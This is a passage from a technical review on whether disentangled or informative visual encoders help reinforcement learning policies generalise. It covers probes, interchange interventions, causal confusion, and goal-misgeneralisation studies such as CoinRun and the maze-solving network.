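DARLA needs a separate stage of encoder training. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) instead adds an objective called TED to ordinary reinforcement learning. A classifier receives the codes of two observations and decides whether the observations are consecutive. Some non-consecutive pairs come from different episodes, where a change of colour reveals that they don't belong together. Others come from the same episode, where the colours match and only things that move can help. The classifier adds up a separate term for each code and cannot combine codes, which pushes the encoder to put each variable in its own code.

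Dunion and colleagues trained agents on a narrow range of colours, then switched to new colours and continued training. Agents trained with TED recovered faster than those trained with the same algorithm alone, and on many tasks their returns did not drop at all. TED also raised the disentanglement score. To compute this score, the researchers held one variable fixed across pairs of observations, randomised the rest, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the fixed variable from the differences between the codes. Adding TED to RAD, an algorithm that trains on altered images, raised the score from 0.88 to 0.99 on the cart-and-pole task and from 0.56 to 0.79 on a finger-spinning task.

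Comparisons with other methods fit the argument less well, because a higher score did not mean better transfer. On the cart-and-pole task with SVEA as the base algorithm, TED raised the score from 0.53 to 0.64. The competing methods CURL and DrQ scored 0.92 and 0.86, but the agents with TED recovered faster than either.

Another experiment replaced TED's classifier with an ordinary linear one that has no separate term for each code. This version still improved on RAD, though less than TED did, so some of the benefit comes from learning about time, whether or not the codes are separate. Dunion and colleagues also acknowledge that the fourth premise can fail. They say returns sometimes drop at first because the policy may still give some weight to the colour codes. Haket's (2025) master's thesis, *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extends TED to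 environments that change during an episode and reports better generalisation in several of them.

### 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

These studies compared a few methods that differed in many ways. Träuble and colleagues instead trained 240 encoders of similar design, measured each one, and checked which measurements predicted the reward of the policies built on it. Half were β-VAEs trained on single images. The other half were Ada-GVAEs, which also learn from pairs of images that differ in only some of the variables. Each half covered every combination of three values of β, two training schedules, and training with or without noise added to the images, with ten random seeds per combination. Every encoder had ten codes.

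They then froze the encoders and trained policy heads on two tasks adapted from CausalWorld. For reaching, they trained 20 heads on each of the 240 encoders (4,800 heads). For pushing, which takes far longer to learn, they trained ten heads on each of 96 encoders (960 heads). They repeated the training with a penalty on the heads' weights, bringing the total to 11,520 heads.

Most of the tests changed the colour of the cube. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, describes how the team divided twelve evenly spaced hues:

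| Colours | Seen by the encoder in training | Seen by the policy head in training |
|---|---|---|
| Four training colours | Yes | Yes |
| Four OOD1 colours | Yes | No |
| Four OOD2 colours | No | No |

OOD stands for "out of distribution". In OOD1, the encoder should still produce accurate codes, so OOD1 mainly tests the head. In OOD2, the codes may be wrong. When Dittadi gave encoders an unfamiliar colour, they often got the cube's rotation wrong as well, even some that had separated the variables perfectly. The third premise can therefore fail however well the encoder separates the variables in training.

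### The generalisation score

Träuble and colleagues measured ordinary informativeness by training probes on 10,000 labelled images and testing them on images of the same kind. For their generalisation score, they trained a small neural network to predict each true variable from the codes using images with one set of colours, then measured its error on images with other colours. The score is the negative of the average error across all variables except colour, so higher is better. They computed separate versions for OOD1 colours, OOD2 colours and photographs of the real robot.

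The encoder described earlier has a position code that is 5 centimetres off for green cubes. A probe trained on red and blue cubes makes no errors when tested on those colours, but testing it on green cubes reveals the shift. A policy head receives the same wrong codes, so a probe can be used in its place. Training a policy head to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computing as training a probe to predict the variables.

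The average error can hide which variables the encoder gets wrong. Suppose one encoder has normalised errors of 0.30 for each joint angle and 0.05 for each coordinate of the cube's position and rotation, while another has 0.05 for each joint angle and 0.20 for each cube coordinate. Their average errors are 0.175 and 0.125, so the second scores better. But these agents receive the joint angles directly and need the encoder only for the cube, so the first is the better choice. In the experiment, the link between the scores and reward came mainly from the cube's position and rotation.

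### What predicted reward

The table gives rank correlations for the reaching task at the end of training, without the penalty on the heads' weights. A value of 1 means the measurement and the reward rank the policies in the same order, and 0 means the two are unrelated. DCI and MIG are the disentanglement scores defined earlier, and modularity is Ridgeway and Mozer's mutual information score.

| Measurement of the encoder | OOD1 reward | OOD1 reward, informativeness held fixed | OOD2 reward |
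|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.32 | | −0.17 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Generalisation score, OOD2 colours | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Generalisation score, real photographs | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.63 |

Informativeness helped to predict reward when the colours were new to the policy head but not to the encoder (OOD1). It did not help when the colours were new to both (OOD2), because an encoder that represents familiar colours accurately may not do so for unfamiliar ones. Similarly, training reward correlated with reward in OOD1 but not in OOD2.

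The generalisation score for OOD2 colours was by far the best predictor of OOD2 reward. The score from real photographs also predicted it well, even though the policies were tested in simulation with new colours, so some encoders seem to be more robust to several kinds of unfamiliar image. Neither score predicted OOD1 reward, but the OOD1 score did correlate with it. The results for pushing were similar but generally weaker.

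The noise in the encoders' training images may account for part of the 0.80 correlation. Half of the encoders trained with noise, and this improved OOD2 reward. If the noise also raised the generalisation scores, the correlation partly reflects the difference between the two halves. The score might then be less useful for choosing among encoders that all trained with noise.

### Holding informativeness fixed

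Disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative, which could explain why policies using them earned slightly more reward. To test this, Träuble and colleagues predicted each policy's success from the five cases with the most similar informativeness, subtracted the prediction from the actual success, and correlated the difference with disentanglement.

Suppose there are eight encoders, and success depends only on informativeness:

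| | Disentangled | Entangled | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High informativeness | 3 encoders | 1 encoder | 0.9 |
| Low informativeness | 1 encoder | 3 encoders | 0.6 |

The disentangled encoders have an average success of (3 × 0.9 + 0.6)/4 = 0.825, which is 0.15 higher than the entangled encoders' average of (0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.675. Informativeness accounts for all of this difference. Encoders with the same informativeness have the same success, so subtracting the success predicted from informativeness leaves a remainder of 0 for every encoder.

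The weak positive correlations in the real data shrank in the same way, from 0.12 to 0.01 for DCI and from 0.21 to 0.10 for MIG. Träuble and colleagues conclude that disentanglement in itself does not seem useful for generalisation in these tasks. The correlation for modularity barely changed, but it was negative, so it is not evidence that disentanglement helps either.

This analysis assumes that informativeness is a confounder, but it could instead be a step on the causal path from disentanglement to reward. If separate codes are easier for a neural network to read, disentangling an encoder would raise its measured informativeness, and through that its reward. The table for the eight encoders would be exactly the same in this case, but disentangling one would raise its expected success by 0.15. So although disentanglement adds little to the prediction once informativeness is known, making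 an encoder more disentangled could still have an effect.

The distinction matters a great deal when deciding how to train the next encoder, but it hardly matters when choosing between finished encoders, because informativeness is easy to measure and predicts OOD1 reward better.

The OOD1 generalisation score has a similar weakness, because its correlation with OOD1 reward disappeared when informativeness was held fixed and the heads' weights were penalised. The OOD2 scores kept most of their predictive power after the same adjustment for informativeness. For example, in the runs without the penalty, the adjustment lowered the correlation for OOD2 colours from 0.80 to 0.59.

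### Could the policy heads have used disentanglement?

If colour has its own code, the head can ignore colour by setting that code's weights to zero, but standard training doesn't push it to rely on few codes. Träuble and colleagues therefore repeated every experiment with L1 regularisation, which penalises the size of the weights in the head's first layer and so pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

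The L1 penalty improved reward under both OOD1 and OOD2 shifts. It barely reduced training reward for reaching, but reduced it considerably more for pushing. The researchers still found no clear link between disentanglement and generalisation, which is partial evidence against the idea that the heads merely lacked an incentive to drop irrelevant codes. The evidence is only partial because an L1 penalty is just one such incentive, and the researchers tried only one schedule per task.

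Disentanglement also had little to correct in this task, because each training episode used one of the four colours at random. Colour therefore did not predict the cube's position, and the head could not gain by using it as a shortcut. In the 2023 experiments by Dunion and colleagues described at the start of this report, colour usually matched body shape in training, and discouraging overlap between codes greatly improved scores after the swap. Those experiments trained the encoders and heads together, so the two results do not conflict directly. Disentanglement may matter more when training contains a misleading correlation.

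### A sphere and a real robot

Träuble and colleagues also tested 960 reaching policies with the cube replaced by a sphere, a shape absent from the training data of both the encoders and the heads. With familiar colours, mean success was 95%, and every policy brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the sphere on average. With OOD1 colours, more than 98.5% of the policies achieved this. With OOD2 colours, almost 70% did, and mean success was above 80%.

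Reaching requires only the object's position, and a sphere occupies much the same part of the image as a cube. The result therefore shows that position codes can still work when the object's shape changes, but not that an encoder could capture how a sphere will roll when the finger pushes it.

The researchers then ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot, with a red cube at two positions and no further training. The generalisation scores again correlated with performance, especially the one computed from real photographs. The researchers picked 50 policies with high scores on those photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes at four positions. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. This figure does not measure how much the selection helped, which would require a comparison with policies chosen at random.

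Adding noise to the encoder's training images also improved performance on the real robot. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations, because the researchers chose which encoders to train with noise. But the noise may have changed several properties of the encoders at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which property was responsible.

### How far the result extends

All 240 encoders were VAEs, and the shifts mainly involved the colour of one object. Later studies cover other encoders and shifts but usually measure fewer properties of each encoder.

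Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested nine pretrained image encoders, including classifiers, a robotics model and an image generator. They trained linear probes to predict the full state of three robot simulators, and policies to imitate demonstrations. Probe accuracy correlated strongly with the policies' success in all three simulators, and more strongly than earlier proxies did, such as how well an encoder separates objects from their background. The encoders' ranking from simulation also held for two tasks on a real robot arm.

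This supports informativeness as a predictor well beyond VAEs. But with only nine encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The probes also received each object's bounding box, so they did not test whether the encoder could locate the object. Dong and colleagues weight every variable equally, including lighting and material, so an encoder can raise its score by tracking nuisance variables. An encoder's score on each variable also depends on which other encoders are in the comparison, because the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1.

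Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, examined a wider range of shifts. Their agents had to find an object in a simulated house whose floor plan, object positions and starting points never changed. The researchers varied wall and floor materials, lighting, sky, clutter and the appearance of objects, one at a time and together. The table gives the success rates of seven of the eight agents:

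| Agent | Training house | All changes together |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder trained end to end | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE encoder | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA encoder | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 encoder | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3, own encoder | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2, own encoder | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 encoder | 0.99 | 0.80 |

MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are image encoders that other researchers had pretrained without labels. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

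Policies using the three frozen encoders had almost the same success in the training house but very different success after the changes. Träuble and colleagues likewise found that performance under familiar conditions is a poor predictor of performance under OOD2 shifts. With DINOv2, success after the changes was 0.66 for PPO and 0.80 for TD-MPC2, so no measurement of the encoder alone could have predicted both figures. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the two agents differ in both learning algorithm and number of trainable parameters, so the gap does not show that planning caused the improvement.

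The size of the change in the image did not reliably predict how much success dropped. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the overall colour distribution by only about one grey level out of 255, but reduced end-to-end PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted the distribution by about five levels and had almost no effect on success. Across all the changes, colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop in success, but this came largely from repainted surfaces, which caused large colour shifts and large drops in success. Among changes that left the surfaces alone, the correlation was only 0.37.

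The drops in success from individual changes do not sum to the drop from all the changes together. For end-to-end PPO, the individual drops sum to 0.94, but the combined drop was 0.64. For TD-MPC2, they sum to 0.34, but the combined drop was 0.45. An encoder might therefore have good generalisation scores for new cube colours and for new lighting, but fail when both change. If the policy will face several changes at once, the probe's test images should contain them together.

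Studies disagree about the value of pretrained encoders in world models. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues found that frozen encoders need not improve generalisation, while Jones and colleagues found benefits under severe visual shifts. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to the earlier tests, which used mild shifts similar to ones the agents had met in training. In those earlier tests, the accuracy of the world model's reward predictions also correlated with generalisation. That accuracy is therefore another candidate measurement, though it requires a trained world model as well as an encoder.

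### Object-centric encoders

Object-centric encoders give each object in a scene its own block of codes, rather than giving each variable its own code. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) compared frozen object-centric encoders with ones that describe the whole image in a single vector or keep a grid of local features. The object-centric encoders generalised better when the tests added distracting objects and changed lighting and textures. However, two of them had trained on robot data, so the structure of the codes was not always the only difference. The real-robot tests used ten attempts per task, so a policy that succeeded in seven could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

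A follow-up, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), tested seven encoders in two simulators and on a real robot arm. Two of the encoders, ResNet-50 and DINOv2, can output either a single vector or a grid of local features, which allows a cleaner comparison. The grid consistently worked better in both familiar and new conditions. Both versions of each encoder used the same pretrained network, so its training data cannot explain the difference. How an agent reads an encoder's output can therefore affect generalisation, so a probe should read the same output as the policy.

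### Higher reward and its causes

Several recent methods aim for disentanglement and earn more reward in new environments. Each method also changes other things, so the higher reward may not come from disentanglement.

Batra (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, combines disentangled codes with associative memory, which matches a new input to stored patterns. The policies worked under visual changes in simulation and on a real robot without further training. The memory could be replacing unfamiliar codes with familiar ones, which an ordinary policy head does not do. If so, disentanglement might help only when paired with the memory, which would be compatible with the negative result for the finger.

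*CATAL* (Cong, Yu and Lan, 2026) applies the idea to offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data on many tasks and must adapt to new ones. Its encoder reads recorded states, actions and rewards instead of images, and its codes should separate causes such as body mass and ground friction. In one kind of test, a variable took a value outside its training range, such as 1.3 times the normal mass after training on 1.0 to 1.2. In these tests, CATAL had the highest average return on all four simulated bodies. On the Ant, it averaged 165, against 136 for the next best method.

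Cong and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective to see which ones mattered. The full method did best throughout. On the Half-Cheetah outside the training range, its average return was −184, compared with −209 when all three parts were removed and between −214 and −252 when only one was. This pattern is hard to explain by disentanglement alone, because if each part helped simply by making the codes more separate, removing all three should have lowered return the most. The only evidence of separation is two-dimensional plots of the codes, which provide no score to compare against return.

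A direct test would change only disentanglement. For the finger, an experimenter could take a frozen encoder with separate codes for x, y and colour, then make a second version by mixing all three with the rotation used earlier. Both versions would contain the same information, and a linear probe would have the same R² on each. The experimenter would then train many heads on each version, using the same colours and random seeds, and test them on new colours. A consistent difference in reward could come only from how the codes arrange the information. Running the test both with random colours and with colours that usually match the cube's position would also show whether separate codes help mainly when training offers a shortcut.

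## Whether the policy uses the variables the encoder tracks

A probe shows which variables are recoverable from the codes, but not which of them affect the agent's actions. The probe and the policy head are separate models and may use the same codes differently.

### Readable and used

Suppose the cube lies 5 centimetres to the left of centre (x = −5) or 5 centimetres to the right (x = 5), and is either blue (c = −1) or red (c = 1). The encoder outputs both variables exactly, and the policy head sends the fingertip to

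target = 0 · x + 5 · c

If every training cube on the right is red and every one on the left is blue, a policy that relies on colour alone can move the finger to touch all of them. A probe predicts x from the codes with an R² of 1. If a blue cube is then placed on the right, at x = 5, the probe still predicts 5, but the finger goes to −5 and misses by 10 centimetres.

Inspecting the weights is enough here, but rarely in a head with several layers, where a code's large first-layer weights can cancel out in the next layer. A zero weight also doesn't prove that the policy ignores a variable, because another code may carry the same variable. A more direct test is to change one code, hold the others fixed and check whether the action changes. Once the interventions on the environment described earlier have shown which codes respond to a variable, this test shows whether the head responds to those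 codes.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. The position code above meets the first condition but fails the second. The third condition helps check codes the head does use. If an encoder's position code is 5 centimetres off for green cubes, and the finger misses green cubes by 5 centimetres in the same direction, the error in the code explains the error in the action.

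### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that reads the wrong variable can still act skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

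Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a fixed device d that follows a rule without pursuing anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R), summed over reward functions
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · p(d), summed over devices

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30 for a policy that went to the goal's old location, so the first explanation made the path millions of times more probable. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost, the values were 72 and 69, which favours the second explanation, the device. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments,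 so their other experiments rely on observing the agents' behaviour.

In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. In a maze, an agent trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

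The CoinRun agent's policy had also learned something different from its value function. The value estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases, away from the position with the highest estimated value. Testing what the value function depends on therefore doesn't establish what the policy depends on, even when both use the same images.

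These results leave open whether the encoders failed to retain information about the coin and the cheese or the heads did not use it. The coin may have had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

### Inside the maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal activations of one of these maze agents. It was trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers then ran it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region, each with a square where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

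A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels whose positive activations followed it. If we treat everything up to this layer as the encoder, the encoder tracks the cheese.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network uses these channels by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, they checked whether this changed the most likely action at the square where the routes split. It did in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location, the second figure should be close to zero. The first could still be below 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the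 old one, or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway.

A control with randomly chosen channels gives a more cautious picture. The researchers measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

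Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed, but 70% of that effect was present even when the location matched. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they expected and suggest that they may have picked channels that have a large effect on actions in general.

The researchers also edited the activations by hand. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 for edits to that channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At those rates, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese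 on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

This agent therefore represents the right variable and uses it, but sometimes goes somewhere else. A model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, given three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from where the routes split to the cheese, and the number of steps between those last two points. Straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same, although only the number of steps affects how quickly the agent can reach the cheese.

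Testing in only one kind of scene can give the wrong answer about whether the policy uses a variable. A policy controlling a robot finger might use the position code when the cube is nearby and the colour code when it is far away, so the experimenter has to change each code across the whole range of scenes. Improving the encoder would not necessarily help such an agent, because the problem is how the rest of the network weighs position against colour.

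### Comparing the network with a causal account

Counting changed actions shows that a code matters, but not whether it matters in the way that the experimenter thinks. A stricter test predicts the new action in advance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) does this with interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Write down a causal account of the behaviour, such as "the cube's position determines where the finger goes".
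2. Choose the codes that are supposed to stand for each variable in the account.
3. Run the agent on a base image and a source image. Copy the chosen codes from the source run into the base run, and record the action.
4. Make the same replacement in the causal account and compare its prediction with the recorded action.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions in which the network and the account produce the same output.

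Take an encoder with one code for position and one for colour, each 0 or 1, and a head that moves the finger left or right. If the two variables are independent and both values are equally common, three different heads give these accuracies:

| What the head does | Position account, position code copied | Colour account, colour code copied |
|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 100% | 50% |
| Follows colour | 50% | 100% |
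| Goes right only if both codes are 1 | 75% | 75% |

With two equally likely actions, 50% is what chance would produce. A probe would predict the position perfectly in all three cases.

The network produces the copied values for real inputs, so they are more natural than an activation set to +5.5. But the combination may still be new to the head if the position comes from one image and everything else from another, and this mismatch may cause some of the changes in action. Two controls help detect such changes. One copies codes from a source image in which the cube has the same position but everything else differs. The other copies an equal number of unrelated codes.

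A variable may also be spread over several codes. For the rotated codes described earlier, a cube at x = 3, y = 1 and c = 0 gives the codes 5/3, 8/3 and −1/3. Changing only x to 0 changes all three codes, to −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The experimenter therefore undoes the rotation, replaces x, and rotates back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method that learns a suitable rotation, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". Researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm until they rotated the activations.

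### A mapping that makes any account fit

The test is worthless if the learned mapping is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof also relies on other assumptions, mainly that every layer retains enough information to tell all inputs apart and can produce every possible output.

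Copying creates mixed states by combining one image as the base with a different one as the source, and 1,000 images give 999,000 such combinations. Most of these states correspond to no real image, so nothing determines where the mapping should send them. A flexible enough mapping can send each one to whichever activations make the head take the predicted action. The account "the finger follows position" could then score almost 100% even for a head that ignores the position code.

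Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear mapping, interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. It was also high for small trained models that could not do the task. With a linear mapping, accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained version of the model they followed through training, and it rose as that model's performance improved.

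Restricting the mapping to rotations is thus the simplest reply, and it works if the network stores its variables linearly, but not all networks do. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store the order of symbols in the size of their activations, in a way that no linear mapping can separate. They argue that the choice of permitted mappings should depend on what the explanation is for, with particular attention to generalisation and prediction.

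Another reply is that the theorem only guarantees that a mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that it would work on unseen inputs. But they also got high accuracies for untrained networks on held-out examples similar to those used to learn the mapping, which weakens this reply. A more demanding test would use different kinds of scenes, such as new combinations of position and colour. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network, with the same type of mapping, also gives a baseline, much as random codes do for MCC.

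A simpler safeguard is possible for an encoder in a simulator, because the experimenter knows the true position in every image. The experimenter can fit the mapping only to predict the true variables and freeze it before looking at the actions, so the mapping can't adapt to the head. If copying the position through this mapping changes the action as predicted, this is evidence that the head uses the position.

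### Choosing among candidate causes

Interventions can also help to build a policy that uses the right variables. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies agents that learn by copying an expert's actions. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking accurately from the light, but the light is an effect of braking. When the network drives the car itself, it doesn't start braking, because it relies on a light that comes on only after it brakes.

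In the game Pong, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol to the screen that showed the previous action. With this extra information, the agent predicted the expert's actions more accurately on held-out examples but earned less reward when it played.

Their remedy starts from a list of n variables, any of which may be a cause of the expert's action. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and each is a mask G of ones and zeros. A single network learns a policy for every mask:

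action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that each variable is multiplied by its entry in the mask, so a 0 hides that variable. During training the masks are random. All the policies come from the same demonstrations, so a further step has to choose among them, and de Haan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- Run the policies in the environment and compare their returns. A policy that relies on the brake light crashes, and one that hides it does not.
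- Find the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.

With 30 variables there are over a billion masks, too many to try them all, so the method fits a linear model that estimates how much each variable adds to the score and uses it to choose which masks to try next. On two control tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. For images, the method first trains a β-VAE and treats its codes as the variables. Running the policies then worked well on three Atari games, but asking the expert did not.

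The method needs disentangled codes because a mask can only keep or hide a whole code. In the rotated encoder, colour contributes to all three codes, so the only mask that removes colour also removes the cube's position. De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of disentanglement by rotating the three input variables of a task in which a car must climb a hill. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was −137 with separate variables and −145 with rotated ones. After 20 questions to the expert, it was −140 with separate variables and −165 with rotated ones. Disentanglement helped here, unlike in the experiment by Träuble and colleagues, where colour was not misleading and the heads could combine codes freely.

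### When the candidates are the wrong ones

A search among candidate causes can find only the variables that were listed as candidates. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour instead of shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation. A camera image stores colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same training reward in each case. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem and a green line,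 but has difficulty with a red line.

The results mostly fit this account. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape, but others that differed only in their random seed preferred the gem. On a plain black background, agents that chose a green line over a red one also tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, with an R² of 0.56. The rest of the variation is unexplained. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

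De Haan and colleagues could look for one correct answer because the expert's actions had fixed causes. Here nothing in training favours one channel over the other, so agents can differ in which one they prefer. An experimenter who tested only "colour" and "shape" would get different answers from different seeds without learning why. Similarly, a finding about which codes one policy head uses may not hold for another, even if both use the same frozen encoder.

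### Intervening on levels and on actions

If the training levels do not separate two goals, the training reward cannot favour the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, therefore change how the levels are chosen. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return, and ordinary training may settle on that policy.

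Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole level and has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible in any mix of levels from the same family.

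In three grid worlds, ordinary training failed until between 1% and 10% of the levels separated the two goals. The adversarial methods usually worked with much lower shares. The strongest one, which calculated regret exactly, succeeded in every world at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. However, exact regret is rarely available, and in a task with keys and chests, the same method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The method changes what the agent learns to pursue, but the researchers measured only behaviour, so they cannot say whether the encoders or the heads improved.

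Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene on a trained agent by adding a small random shift to every action, and record the states, actions and total reward. One learned function condenses each episode into a single number, Z, and a second condenses the shifts into a single change to Z. Training makes a simple model, in which Z affects the total reward linearly, respond to the shifts as the real system does. Each function is a sum of separate terms for each variable at each time, so a person can see which variables contribute to Z and when.

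Kekić and colleagues used the method on a task in which an agent has to swing a pendulum upright, and found that one policy performed better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The average rewards were −28.0 and −30.4 for starts on the two sides. A second policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the method correctly showed that more torque in the negative direction would have prevented this. For a robot that plays table tennis, they found that swinging too early lowered the reward, and that balls towards the outside edge of the table or close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the finding about difficult balls.

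These agents received physical quantities as numbers, and Kekić and colleagues note that images may need extra processing. Shifting an image-based agent's actions would also leave it unclear whether the encoder represented the scene incorrectly or the head chose a poor action from a correct representation. An experimenter could apply the random shifts to the codes instead. The learned function would then show which codes affect the total reward and when, including codes that matter only when the finger is within a few centimetres of touching the cube.
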